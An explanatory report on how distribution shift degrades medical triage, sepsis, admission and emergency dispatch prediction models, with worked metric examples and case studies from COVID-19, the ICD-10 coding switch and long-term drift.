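# Detecting distribution shift in medical triage and emergency response models, and the cost of detecting it late

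## Which models are used in triage and emergency response, and what does it mean for their data to shift?

Triage means sorting patients by urgency when more arrive than staff can treat at once. In an emergency department, a nurse does this within minutes of a patient's arrival, usually on a five-level scale, and the level determines who goes straight to a doctor and who waits. Many hospitals and emergency services now use predictive models to support this and similar decisions. These models are programs, fitted to past patients' records, that estimate a new patient's risk from the facts about that patient.

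Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build such a model and the data it now receives. Gradual shift is usually called drift. Estimates can become inaccurate even when the model itself has not changed, for example because a laboratory switches to a new blood test or a care home opens nearby.

### The main kinds of model

A triage model in an emergency department takes what the nurse records on arrival, such as age, vital signs and main complaint, and recommends a level of urgency. These models are meant to improve on triage by nurses, who have little time and information and whose judgement varies. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medicine*, a viewpoint article, cites a systematic review that found several studies in which triage identified fewer than 80% of the patients who later became critically ill or died in hospital.

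A related kind of model predicts whether a patient will be admitted to hospital. Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, trained one on about 1.8 million past visits to the six emergency departments of the Mount Sinai system in New York. It uses demographics, vital signs, past diagnoses, counts of earlier visits, the text of the triage note and the urgency level that the nurse has just assigned. From these it estimates the probability that the patient will need a hospital bed, so that bed managers could reserve a bed hours before a doctor finishes the examination. On 46,912 visits in September and October 2024, the model identified 70.8% of later admissions, compared with 64.8% for the nurses. The team had not yet connected the model to live bed planning.

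Models that warn of sepsis or deterioration keep running after triage. Sepsis is organ failure caused by infection, and early treatment saves lives. The models use vital signs, laboratory results, medication records and nursing notes, and a warning can lead to earlier antibiotics, fluids, closer monitoring or a review by a senior doctor (*Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*). By August 2025, 731 hospitals used version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, according to its maker, the records company Epic Systems. Every 15 minutes, it combines 66 inputs into a score from 0 to 100 for each patient. When the score passes a threshold chosen by the health system, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*).

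Scan prioritisation models estimate the likelihood that an X-ray or CT image shows an urgent finding, such as bleeding in the brain, and move the scan up or down the radiologist's reading list accordingly. Emergency call support tools use the caller's speech or the call-taker's notes to estimate, for example, the chance of a cardiac arrest, which affects which ambulance is sent and how fast. Disaster tools often make predictions about places rather than patients. They use satellite images, sensor readings or messages from the public to produce damage maps or forecasts of need, which coordinators use to decide where to send teams.

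Some models in the literature have not been used in patient care. In one experiment that Smithsonian Magazine describes, researchers gave an AI system and two doctors the records of 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, starting with the sparse notes from triage. The experiment did not affect anyone's care, so its results are less useful than evidence from a tool that nurses use on patients as they arrive.

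### A triage tool in use

Taylor and colleagues provided such evidence in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (2025), a before-and-after study in three emergency departments of one health system in the northeastern United States. In *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026) reuse that study's data for an economic evaluation and explain how the tool works. Taylor is also a co-author of the 2026 paper, and its first author works for the company Danaher Diagnostics.

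The nurse enters age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, chief complaint and active medical problems. An algorithm specific to that hospital then estimates the probabilities of critical care (death in hospital or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery within 12 hours of the decision on where the patient goes next, and admission to any ward. If the probability of critical care or surgery passes a set threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2, the most urgent. For other patients, the probability of admission guides the choice among levels 3, 4 and 5. The recommendation appears within seconds with a short written explanation, and the nurse can assign a different level.

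The study covered 174,648 visits from the 180 days before and after each department switched on the tool. The departments did this on different dates between May 2021 and April 2023. The share of patients at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the share at level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. The median stay dropped from 311 to 292 minutes, and after adjusting for other influences, the researchers attributed 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool. A news report, *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), adds that nurses became better at spotting patients who would need critical care, and that the sickest patients left the department for critical care more than two hours sooner.

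It is harder to say how much of this the tool caused. The two groups of patients came from the six months before and the six months after a given date, so they differed by season, and statistical adjustment can only partly correct for that. Nurses who often agreed with the recommendation generally did better than the algorithm alone, and nurses who seldom agreed did worse, but Taylor's team conceded that the nurses who often agreed may already have had better clinical judgement. The study also did not establish whether patients fared better after they left the department.

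The tool's estimates can affect the care of many patients. After the tool was introduced, roughly one visit in nine moved into the low-urgency levels, where patients often go to a fast-track area without a bed. Its recommendations depend on thresholds that people set for the predicted probabilities. If those probabilities drifted away from the true risks, the tool would keep applying the same thresholds, and some patients would get a lower priority than their condition requires, which is called under-triage.

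### Measuring how well a model works

A hypothetical emergency department sees 200 patients a day, 10 of whom need critical care. Its model raises an alert for any patient whose score passes a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of critical patients who get an alert. Here it is 0.90, so the model catches 9 and misses 1. Specificity is the share of the other patients who get no alert. Here it is 0.85, so 15% of those 190 patients, or 28.5 a day on average, trigger a false alert.

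The staff who answer the alerts experience neither figure directly. They notice how many alerts are right, the positive predictive value, which is 9 out of 37.5, or 24%. Written with the proportion of patients who need critical care (5%), the calculation is

positive predictive value = (0.90 × 0.05) ÷ (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.95) = 0.24.

The formula includes the proportion of critical patients, so its result changes when that proportion changes. For example, the result would change if critical cases halved to 5 a day while total attendance stayed at 200.

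| Per day | 10 critical patients | 5 critical patients |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 9 | 4.5 |
| Missed critical patients | 1 | 0.5 |
| False alerts | 28.5 | 29.25 |
| All alerts | 37.5 | 33.75 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 24% | about 13% |

Sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, but about seven in eight alerts are now false. Nurses still answer about 34 alerts a day, only slightly fewer than before, and they have more reason to stop taking them seriously.

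Prevalence has the same effect in real hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 of the Epic model at four US health systems, setting the threshold at each to give 60% sensitivity. Specificity was higher at MetroHealth in Cleveland (0.96) than at Oregon Health & Science University (0.88), but a smaller share of alerts were correct in Cleveland (20%) than in Oregon (26%), because sepsis was more than three times as common among the Oregon patients.

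Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* cites one sepsis model with a specificity of 98% that caught only 26% of cases, and another that caught 90% at a specificity of 64%. Researchers compare models without fixing a threshold by using the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, pooled four studies of adult emergency patients and found an AUROC of 0.874 for critical care or deterioration. In the invented department, 10 critical and 190 other patients make 1,900 such pairs a day, and a model with that AUROC would rank about 1,660 of them correctly.

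They also warn that a good AUROC does not establish good performance at the threshold a hospital works with. Nor does AUROC measure calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which outcomes occur. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that gave every patient twice their true risk would have the same AUROC as one that gave the true risk. When a model is well calibrated, one in ten of the patients it gives a 10% risk will have the outcome. Ashour and El-Banna found that studies of triage models often reported calibration poorly. This is a problem for tools like the one Taylor and colleagues studied, which compare a predicted probability with a fixed cut-off.

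Some models produce a score rather than a probability. A score of 40 on the Epic scale does not mean a 40% risk, and the meaning of a score varies between hospitals. Wong and colleagues report that the score that gave 60% sensitivity was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, even though each site had tuned the model to its own past patients. If each hospital used that score as its alert threshold, a patient with a score of 20 would set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory.

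### Three kinds of shift

Here x is a patient's inputs and y is the outcome, which statisticians also call the label. p(x) is the mix of patients who arrive, p(y) is how common the outcome is, and p(y|x) is the risk for a patient with given inputs. A risk model estimates p(y|x) from old records. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of shift by which of these quantities changes and what stays the same.

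In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. If a care home opens near the hospital, the average arrival is older, but an 85-year-old with low blood pressure is in as much danger as before. A model that had learned the true risk for every kind of patient would still be accurate, but real models learn it well only for the kinds of patient who were common in the old records. If those records included few 85-year-olds, the model's estimates for that group were already rough, and it now makes them more often.

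In label shift, the frequency of outcomes, p(y), changes, but patients with a given outcome look the same as before, so p(x|y) stays the same. Dolin and colleagues give the seasonal rise and fall of influenza as an example, and the halving of critical cases in the invented department is another. Label shift does not change a model's sensitivity or specificity, because each is measured among patients with a given outcome, but the model does lose its calibration.

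Bayes' rule gives the size of the error. The true odds equal the predicted odds multiplied by the ratio of the new base odds to the old, which here is (0.025 ÷ 0.975) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.95), or about 0.49. A patient with a predicted risk of 30% now has a true risk of about 17%. The opposite change is more dangerous. If critical cases doubled to 20 a day, a patient with a predicted risk of 10% would have a true risk of 19%, and a threshold set at 15% would put that patient in too low a category.

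In concept drift, p(y|x) itself changes, so the same readings carry a different risk. For example, older tests for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, were positive almost only after a heart attack. Newer high-sensitivity tests can be positive in a variety of conditions, so a model that learned "troponin detected" from the older tests will overstate the danger for many patients. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) list this case in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. The paper also lists the change in what a fever meant when COVID-19 arrived, which led the University of Michigan Hospital to switch off its sepsis alerts in April 2020.

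These categories overlap in practice. Strictly, concept drift leaves p(x) unchanged, but a new disease usually changes both who comes to hospital and what their symptoms mean. Label shift also changes p(y|x), as the 30% patient shows, and Dolin and colleagues list changes in how common an outcome is among the causes of concept drift. The distinction is still useful for repairing a model, because a single correction factor corrects the whole scale after pure label shift, whereas after concept drift the model has to relearn some of its relationships.

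Each of the three is harmful only when it worsens the model's performance by more than a tolerance set in advance. Dolin and colleagues write this as a test of whether the drop in performance exceeds a limit τ, which has to reflect how large a drop would matter clinically. A department could, for instance, set τ at five percentage points of sensitivity and treat any smaller drop as noise.

### What makes the data change

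In their letter, Finlayson and colleagues group the causes of dataset shift into changes in technology, changes in population and setting, and changes in behaviour. Their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* collects the evidence. Much of that evidence comes from outside emergency care, but the same mechanisms apply within it.

A hospital's mix of patients changes when it merges with another hospital or takes over practices in a different area. Patients also change their behaviour, for example by seeking care with few or no symptoms after a celebrity's diagnosis makes the news.

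The frequency of a disease varies by season and by hospital. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* describes a model trained on data in which 48.4% of X-rays were abnormal, then used at a general hospital where 27.9% were. The model's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, fell from 0.831 to 0.653. As in the example of the invented department, the lower frequency alone would cause some of that drop. The rest could have come from different scanners or a different mix of diseases. Many of the cases the model missed were rib and collarbone fractures, which made up 0.46% of its training examples.

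Equipment matters because models learn whatever predicts the outcome in their training data, whether or not it is medically relevant. One hip-fracture model relied partly on the scanner used and the date of the order. When researchers compared only images that matched on such details, its performance dropped significantly. If a hospital had replaced its scanner, the model could suddenly have become unreliable.

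Coding and software changes can be just as abrupt. When American hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the international disease codes, one diagnostic category in six immediately rose or fell in frequency by more than 20% in claims data from over 18 million adults. After the US government's Medicare and Medicaid agency introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while the recorded death rate among sepsis patients fell. In the data reaching a model trained on the earlier codes, sepsis would have appeared to become more common and less deadly. A model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly performed worse when the hospital replaced its data management software, because the new system recorded identical measurements in a slightly different form.

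Changes in clinical practice are the least visible cause of data shift. In one study, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the time at which a doctor ordered the test was more useful to a predictive model than the result. The order reflects the doctor's worry about the patient. If the hospital then starts ordering the test for every arrival as part of a standard bundle, the order no longer reflects that worry, and it can raise the risk scores of patients nobody is worried about. Similarly, the Mount Sinai admission model uses the nurse's urgency level as an input, so a new triage course for nurses would change the model's data even if the patients stayed the same.

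Some of these causes are easier to anticipate than others. A software migration or a new assay is scheduled, so a hospital can check its models that week. A gradual change has no particular date that would prompt a check. In England, for example, the spread of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, made a cardiovascular risk model's predictions less accurate over time.

### Why the model gives no sign of failing

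A predictive model returns a number for any input that fits its format. It does not compare today's patient with the patients in its training data unless developers add a separate check. The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* notes that a skin-image system that cannot recognise an unfamiliar input may give a confident answer when it would be safer to defer to a doctor. In one competition, the best algorithm's balanced accuracy fell from 82.0% to 58.8% on a set of images closer to clinical variety, but it still produced an answer each time.

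A model can also keep producing output when data are missing. Nover and colleagues built their admission model to handle gaps, which is sensible because some measurement is always missing in a busy department. An empty triage note enters the model as blank text, and the software for the other inputs accepts missing values. If a faulty connection stopped delivering blood pressures, such a model could still return a probability in the usual range for every patient, with no error message. The written explanations in the triage tool that Taylor and colleagues studied would not help much, because they describe which inputs raised or lowered the score, and the software can generate them just as fluently when the score is wrong.

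The number of alerts is also a poor guide. Suppose sensitivity in the hypothetical department falls from 0.90 to 0.80. The model now misses two critical patients a day instead of one, but the average number of daily alerts falls only from 37.5 to 36.5. Chance alone moves that number by about five in either direction from one day to the next. The extra missed patient is among the 160 or so who got no alert, and the department can identify that person only after it learns how each of them fared.

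## What happened to hospital models when conditions changed?

Researchers usually study shift by training a model on a hospital's early records and testing it on later ones. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) noted that most studies of performance over time used registries or research datasets. A model in live use may receive its inputs later or in a different form. Most of the published cases also predate 2025, so they provide little evidence of how well current models perform when conditions change. There are, however, figures from live use of the Epic Sepsis Model at hospitals that were running it when COVID-19 arrived.

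### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of COVID-19

The University of Michigan was using an earlier version of the model when it switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked whether other hospitals had seen the same rise in alerts. They collected scores recorded from November 2019 to late April 2020 at four health systems in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri. They applied an alert threshold of 6 at every hospital, allowed at most one alert per patient per day, and lined the hospitals up by the week of their first COVID-19 case.

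| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The number of patients fell by 35% between the first row and the fifth, while daily alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with an alert rose at most of the larger hospitals but varied among the smaller ones.

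In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, who headed the committee overseeing such models there, recalled that nurses had warned of alerts at levels that "felt untenable". The hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

Cancelled planned operations explain part of the rise. Surgical patients who are otherwise well rarely trigger a sepsis alert, so their absence raises the share of patients with an alert, but not the number of alerts. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered one, the original 953 alerts a day would have been only 14% of the 6,634 patients who remained. The additional 410 alerts a day came from higher scores among hospitalized patients.

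Some of the extra alerts were probably right, since more than a quarter of people in hospital with COVID-19 in the first wave died or were moved to intensive care. Others may have come from concept drift, because the model predated the virus. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their counts cannot distinguish correct alerts from those caused by drift. The counts also don't show whether turning off the alerts delayed anyone's treatment. The model was already weak before the pandemic, missing two-thirds of sepsis cases in Michigan's data from 2018 and 2019, according to DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*.

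A correct alert could also have led staff to the wrong response, because many hospitals had built their sepsis procedures around bacterial infection. Anyone monitoring the total number of alerts would have noticed the change late. In the first week after the first case, the total fell slightly, from 921 to 911 a day, although the share of patients with an alert had already started to rise.

### Emergency admissions in Southampton

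Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, could measure accuracy because they knew how each visit had ended. They used 40,309 attendances at Southampton General Hospital in England, from April 2019 onwards, to build a model that predicts at triage whether an adult will be admitted. They tested it on 37,367 later attendances before the national lockdown of 23 March 2020, and on 4,726 from then until the end of April.

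The AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.826. This means that out of every 1,000 pairs of one patient who had the predicted outcome and one who didn't, the model ranked about 30 more in the wrong order. The loss was modest given how much the patients had changed. People with minor injuries had stopped coming in, the average patient was older, and a much larger share needed a hospital bed.

The positive predictive value nevertheless rose over the same weeks, because admission had become more common. When Duckworth and colleagues fixed the sensitivity at 75%, they found that the model wrongly predicted admission for more of the patients who went home. A hospital that tracked only positive predictive value would have concluded that its model was improving.

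The weekly AUROC was also slow to change. In early March it was still within its usual margin of error, although patients' behaviour and the department's routines had already changed.

The record system caused some of the trouble. At first it had no category for COVID-19, so staff tended to enter a vague complaint such as "unwell adult" and note specific signs, such as low oxygen, in a secondary field. When the hospital later added a category, a model trained before the pandemic would have treated it as missing information.

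Duckworth and colleagues proposed tracking each input's contribution to the predictions from week to week with SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among its inputs. The contribution of breathing rate peaked in December 2019, possibly because of influenza, and again in March 2020. Tracking these contributions could show staff what is changing, sometimes before performance drops. However, the researchers could not tell whether performance had dropped because of covariate shift or concept drift.

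Other models also deteriorated during the pandemic, including one that predicted hospital deaths in Toronto, but some did not. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues tested models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, with about 370,000 cases between them. They trained the models on earlier years and tested them on later ones, up to 2021. AUROC did not change significantly from year to year, and alerts did not surge during the pandemic. Most of the researchers worked for Dedalus HealthCare, a software company, and were testing models they had built.

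Even there, calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, though not for kidney injury. This may be because the researchers identified sepsis and delirium from hospital discharge codes, but kidney injury by clinical criteria. A change in coding habits could look like a change in risk for the first two conditions only. The researchers also estimated the net benefit of acting on the predictions, which weighs correct alerts against false ones, and found no significant change at the thresholds that mattered.

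### Six years of bed forecasts in Western Australia

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, used all 589,310 visits to the emergency department of a medium-sized Perth hospital from 2016 to 2023. They used the 2016 and 2017 visits to train a model that predicts admissions, then tested it, unchanged, on each quarter from 2018 to 2023. Tests over this period can show how a model's performance changes over several years, which a few weeks of pandemic data cannot. The model used what the triage nurse had recorded and the time since the patient's last visit and last admission.

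The model gives each patient a probability of admission, and the sum of a day's probabilities is a forecast of the beds needed. Williams and colleagues compared that forecast with the actual number of admissions and averaged the difference over each quarter. They also ran two other versions of the model, one retrained every six months and the other every three.

| | Training period, 2016–2017 | No retraining, 2018–2023 | Retrained half-yearly | Retrained quarterly |
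|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.012 | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.028 |
| Daily bed error | 0.04 | 7.42 | 4.02 | 4.48 |

(The paper's abstract swaps the bed errors of the two retrained versions. These are the figures in its results table.)

The untouched model ranked patients slightly better in the later years than in the training period, but its bed forecasts were off by an average of 7.42 beds, about 12% of the roughly 62 emergency patients the hospital admitted each day between 2018 and 2023. Chance alone would put a single day's forecast off by about four beds, but the average error in the training period was near zero because high and low days cancelled out over time. An average error of 7.42 beds means that the forecast was consistently too high or consistently too low within a typical quarter.

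Expected calibration error measures the same problem within bands of predicted risk. Researchers take the gap between the average predicted risk and the observed rate in each band, then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more patients. These gaps can widen while the model still ranks patients well, as a small example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a department sees 200 patients a day in three risk groups, and a new outpatient clinic then lets doctors send more of them home.

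| Patients a day | Predicted risk | Predicted admissions | True risk after the change | True admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 5% | 5 |
| 60 | 40% | 24 | 30% | 18 |
| 40 | 80% | 32 | 75% | 30 |
| 200 | | 66 | | 53 |

The forecast is now 13 beds too high every day, and the expected calibration error has risen from zero to 0.065. But the model still ranks the groups correctly, and AUROC rises from 0.81 to 0.85 because fewer patients from the low-risk group are admitted, which makes the two outcomes easier to tell apart. The model is as useful as before for deciding which patient is most likely to need a bed, but it is misleading for deciding how many beds to keep free.

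In Perth, accuracy and the Brier score were reassuring, as AUROC was. Accuracy rose from 81.4% to 83.0%. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, fell from 0.129 to 0.119 (lower is better). But the Brier score depends on both ranking and calibration, so a gain in one can hide a loss in the other.

Most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022. The worst quarter was the first of 2022, when Western Australia had its first major wave of COVID-19. Other changes had started much earlier. The mix of recorded complaints differed strongly from the training years in all but one of the 24 quarters, and patients were returning to the department more often. The admission rate also fell, from 31.8% in 2018 to 28.1% in 2022. For that reason alone, a model that assumed the 2016–2017 rate would have predicted about five too many admissions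 a day in 2022.

Retraining cut the bed error by 40% or more, but the error still grew over the six years. At each retraining, the researchers added the newest visits to all the old ones. By the start of 2022, visits from the most recent quarter made up less than 5% of the training data, and none of them came from the wave that was about to arrive.

Williams and colleagues found no significant difference between the two schedules and suggested that retraining twice a year may be enough. They tested only retraining on an ever-growing archive, and a model that discards old visits might gain more from frequent updates. The study was also a simulation at a single hospital. Nobody used its forecasts to assign beds, so it doesn't measure how the errors would have affected patients.

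### A new set of diagnosis codes

In October 2015, the United States switched from the ninth to the tenth edition of the disease codes (ICD-9 to ICD-10), which raised the number of codes from about 13,000 to 68,000. *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* (Ellis, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) measured the resulting jumps in diagnoses recorded in insurance claims.

In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) tested how such a change could affect sepsis prediction, using the records of about 50,000 intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from 2008 to 2019. The commercial models were not public, so the team built its own from the inputs that two companies, Epic and Dascena, were known to use. The Epic inputs included diagnosis codes for nine long-term conditions, while the Dascena inputs were little more than vital signs and age.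 The team trained all the models on data from 2008–2010 and tested them on later patients without retraining.

| AUROC | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, Epic's inputs | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Same, without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression, Epic's inputs | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Same, without diagnosis codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
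| Neural network, Dascena's inputs | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |

By the last period, the neural network with Epic's inputs was barely better than chance. It was trained only on the old codes and could not use the new ones, so it lost information about conditions such as diabetes and heart failure. Without the codes as inputs, most of the decline in performance disappeared. The codes had also improved performance very little. When Yang and colleagues mixed all the years at random for training and testing, the network scored 0.787 with the codes and 0.783 without them.

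By contrast, the logistic regression, a simpler kind of model, lost 0.08 both with and without the codes, so something other than coding must have caused the loss.

One possible cause that Yang and colleagues found was a drop in how often staff took samples to look for infection. Between the first period and the last, screening tests for MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant bacterium, fell by 86%, and swabs fell by 57%. Under the researchers' definition, a case of sepsis begins only when doctors have ordered both antibiotics and a sample. As early sampling declined, the average recorded start of sepsis moved from 9 to 12 hours after arrival in intensive care, so the label had changed along with clinical practice. Clinicians the team interviewed thought the hospital's mergers and partnerships might have changed its patients and its practice.

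None of these figures describes the performance of Epic's or Dascena's own products. A hospital would also be unlikely to leave a model relying on discontinued codes for years. It would translate between the old codes and the new ones. Translation helps but is imperfect. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* (Lee, Yin and Zhang, 2023) reports that 27% of the old diagnosis codes have a complicated correspondence with the new ones and 3% have none.

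Lee and colleagues converted the codes with the US government's official tables and still saw performance drop. They trained a model to predict heart failure and stroke from the insurance claims of people with coronary artery disease, using data up to the end of 2013, and tracked its AUROC monthly. The AUROC fell gradually for almost two years, then rapidly between October and December 2015. These are long-range predictions rather than emergency ones, but the monthly figures show when the sharp drop happened far more precisely than three-year averages can.

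Fernández-Narro (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, also studied the Boston hospital's records, using 239,246 admissions and grouping old and new codes into shared chapters. He trained a separate model on each year's admissions to predict deaths in hospital, then tested each model on patients from all twelve years. The models generally did better when the training and test years were on the same side of the switch to the new codes. The share of patients who died stayed about the same, so it cannot explain the pattern. The timing is approximate because the database disguises admission dates to protect patients, so any year may be off by one.

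### Decline without a triggering event

Performance can also decline without a particular event to cause it. Young and Steele (2022) followed four models that predict, at emergency admission, whether a patient will die in hospital. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) summarises the study, which used 1.83 million Maryland discharge records from 2016 to 2018, after the coding change and before COVID-19. The models remained effective for more than a year after training, then declined gradually enough that Young and Steele recommended planned retraining.

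Cross-validation, the usual check before launch, had given little indication of how long the models would stay accurate. Developers divide their records into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. The test patients come from the same period as the training patients, so the result does not measure how well the model will work two years later.

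Guan and colleagues also describe a nine-year study of seven kidney injury models. The models' ability to rank patients by risk stayed stable throughout, but their calibration worsened as the condition's frequency changed and as the risk associated with some inputs changed. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (2017), which followed models for kidney injury and death among US veterans in hospital, linked growing overprediction to falling event rates. The problem affected every modelling method it compared, and regression models needed updating more often than machine learning models such as random forests. The Perth results repeat this older finding in an emergency department.

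Some models do not slowly decline, or at least not visibly. Ryu, Hinton and colleagues reported no evidence of drift in a model in real use across several emergency departments, even though those departments kept changing how they worked (*Real World Performance of Emergency Department Admission Prediction AI Model*, a conference abstract from the Mayo Clinic).

### Sudden changes, slow changes and misleading figures

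How quickly a change happens does not determine how easy it is to detect. The coding switch happened on a known date, but pooling all the years would have hidden it. The decline in Perth took years, and watching AUROC more closely would not have revealed it.

| Case | Speed | What got worse or shifted | Figure that would have missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alerts, 24 US hospitals | Weeks | Share of patients with an alert | Total alerts, in the first week |
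| Admissions, Southampton | Weeks | AUROC and false alarms | Positive predictive value, which rose |
| Sepsis models, Boston | Sudden with the new codes, slow with sampling habits | AUROC | AUROC with all years mixed together |
| Admissions, Perth | Years, with the worst quarter in early 2022 | Calibration and bed forecasts | AUROC, accuracy and Brier score, which all improved |
| Deaths after emergency admission, Maryland | Gradual, after more than a year | Overall performance | Cross-validation before launch |
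| Kidney injury models | Nine years | Calibration | AUROC |

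## How does shift affect models for emergency calls, dispatch and disasters?

Models used outside the hospital can go wrong in two ways. Conditions can drift, for example when dispatchers start filling in a form differently, and this is the main risk for models used in call centres and demand forecasting. A single event, such as an exceptionally large earthquake, can also be unlike anything in the training data, even when nothing else has changed. This is the bigger danger for disaster tools, and the event may be over before anyone can check a single prediction.

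### Recognising a cardiac arrest by phone

The review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* reports that dispatchers fail to recognise up to 25% of cardiac arrests outside hospital during the first call, and so miss the chance to talk the caller through chest compressions. Copenhagen's emergency service tried to help dispatchers with a model that processes the conversation live and updates the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. If the probability passes a threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's screen.

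Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues tested the model in a randomised trial from September 2018 to December 2019 (*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, 2021). They hid the alert from dispatchers in about half of the calls where the model suspected an arrest. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of confirmed arrests with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

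The trial also tested whether the model would perform as well on live calls as it had on recordings. In an earlier study of recorded calls, its sensitivity was 84.1% and its specificity 97.3%. In live use they were 85.0% and 97.4%, so there was no sign of a harmful shift. But both studies covered the same city and language, and the trial ended before COVID-19 reached Denmark.

Downtime, a more ordinary problem, reduced the model's usefulness far more. The model processed only 74.7% of the 226,130 calls. Blomberg and colleagues found that the outages affected arrests and other calls equally, so the model's sensitivity was about 64% over all calls, compared with 85% over the calls it processed. Monitoring only the calls with a score would not have revealed this drop.

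### Choosing who gets the next ambulance

In the Swedish regions of Uppsala and Västmanland, dispatchers used a model to choose between low-priority patients waiting for the same ambulance. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the model that ran from February 2021 to December 2024. A choice counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest National Early Warning Score, a points total for abnormal vital signs that crews measured on arrival.

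Across 1,245 such situations, dispatchers chose correctly 68.3% of the time with the model and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time. The difference between working with and without the model was only just statistically significant, and Spangler and colleagues warn that repeating the random step that fills in missing vital signs could change whether it is significant.

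Changes in dispatchers' habits could cause this model's inputs to drift. Of its 2,367 inputs, 1,432 were words and word pairs from the dispatchers' free-text notes, and another 861 were combinations of questions and answers on the call centre's form. *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting* (Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues, 2019) had tested an earlier version on patients from 2018. The team added the notes later because they improved the predictions, but the model's inputs now change whenever dispatchers write differently.

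A monitoring committee therefore tracked the correlation between the risk scores and the early warning scores. Early in the trial, the committee suspected a decline, and the researchers retrained the model on newer data in December 2021. They retrained it again in June 2024, when the second region joined. In their final analysis, they found no decline in the correlation with the number of months since the latest update.

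That is encouraging for a model that people monitored and updated, but it does not mean that such a model would be safe without monitoring and updates. The estimate is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.01 a month to a gain of 0.01, and a monthly loss of 0.01 would add up to 0.3 over the 30 months between the two updates.

Neither the Danish nor the Swedish trial tested a model in a new language or with a new set of questions. The Swedish model's 861 question-and-answer inputs might match nothing on a different form, and developers would then have to rebuild the model rather than adjust it.

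### When demand changed in 2020

Ambulance services and emergency departments also forecast how many people will need them, to plan staffing. These forecasts are unusually easy to check because the label is the next day's or month's count.

*The Accuracy of Predictive Analytics in Forecasting Emergency Department Volume* (Napoli, Smith-Shain and colleagues, 2023) reports on monthly forecasts at four emergency departments. The average error was 3.88% in the 23 months before COVID-19 and 15.21% during the 25 months of the pandemic. For a department with 5,000 visits a month, those are errors of about 190 and 760 visits.

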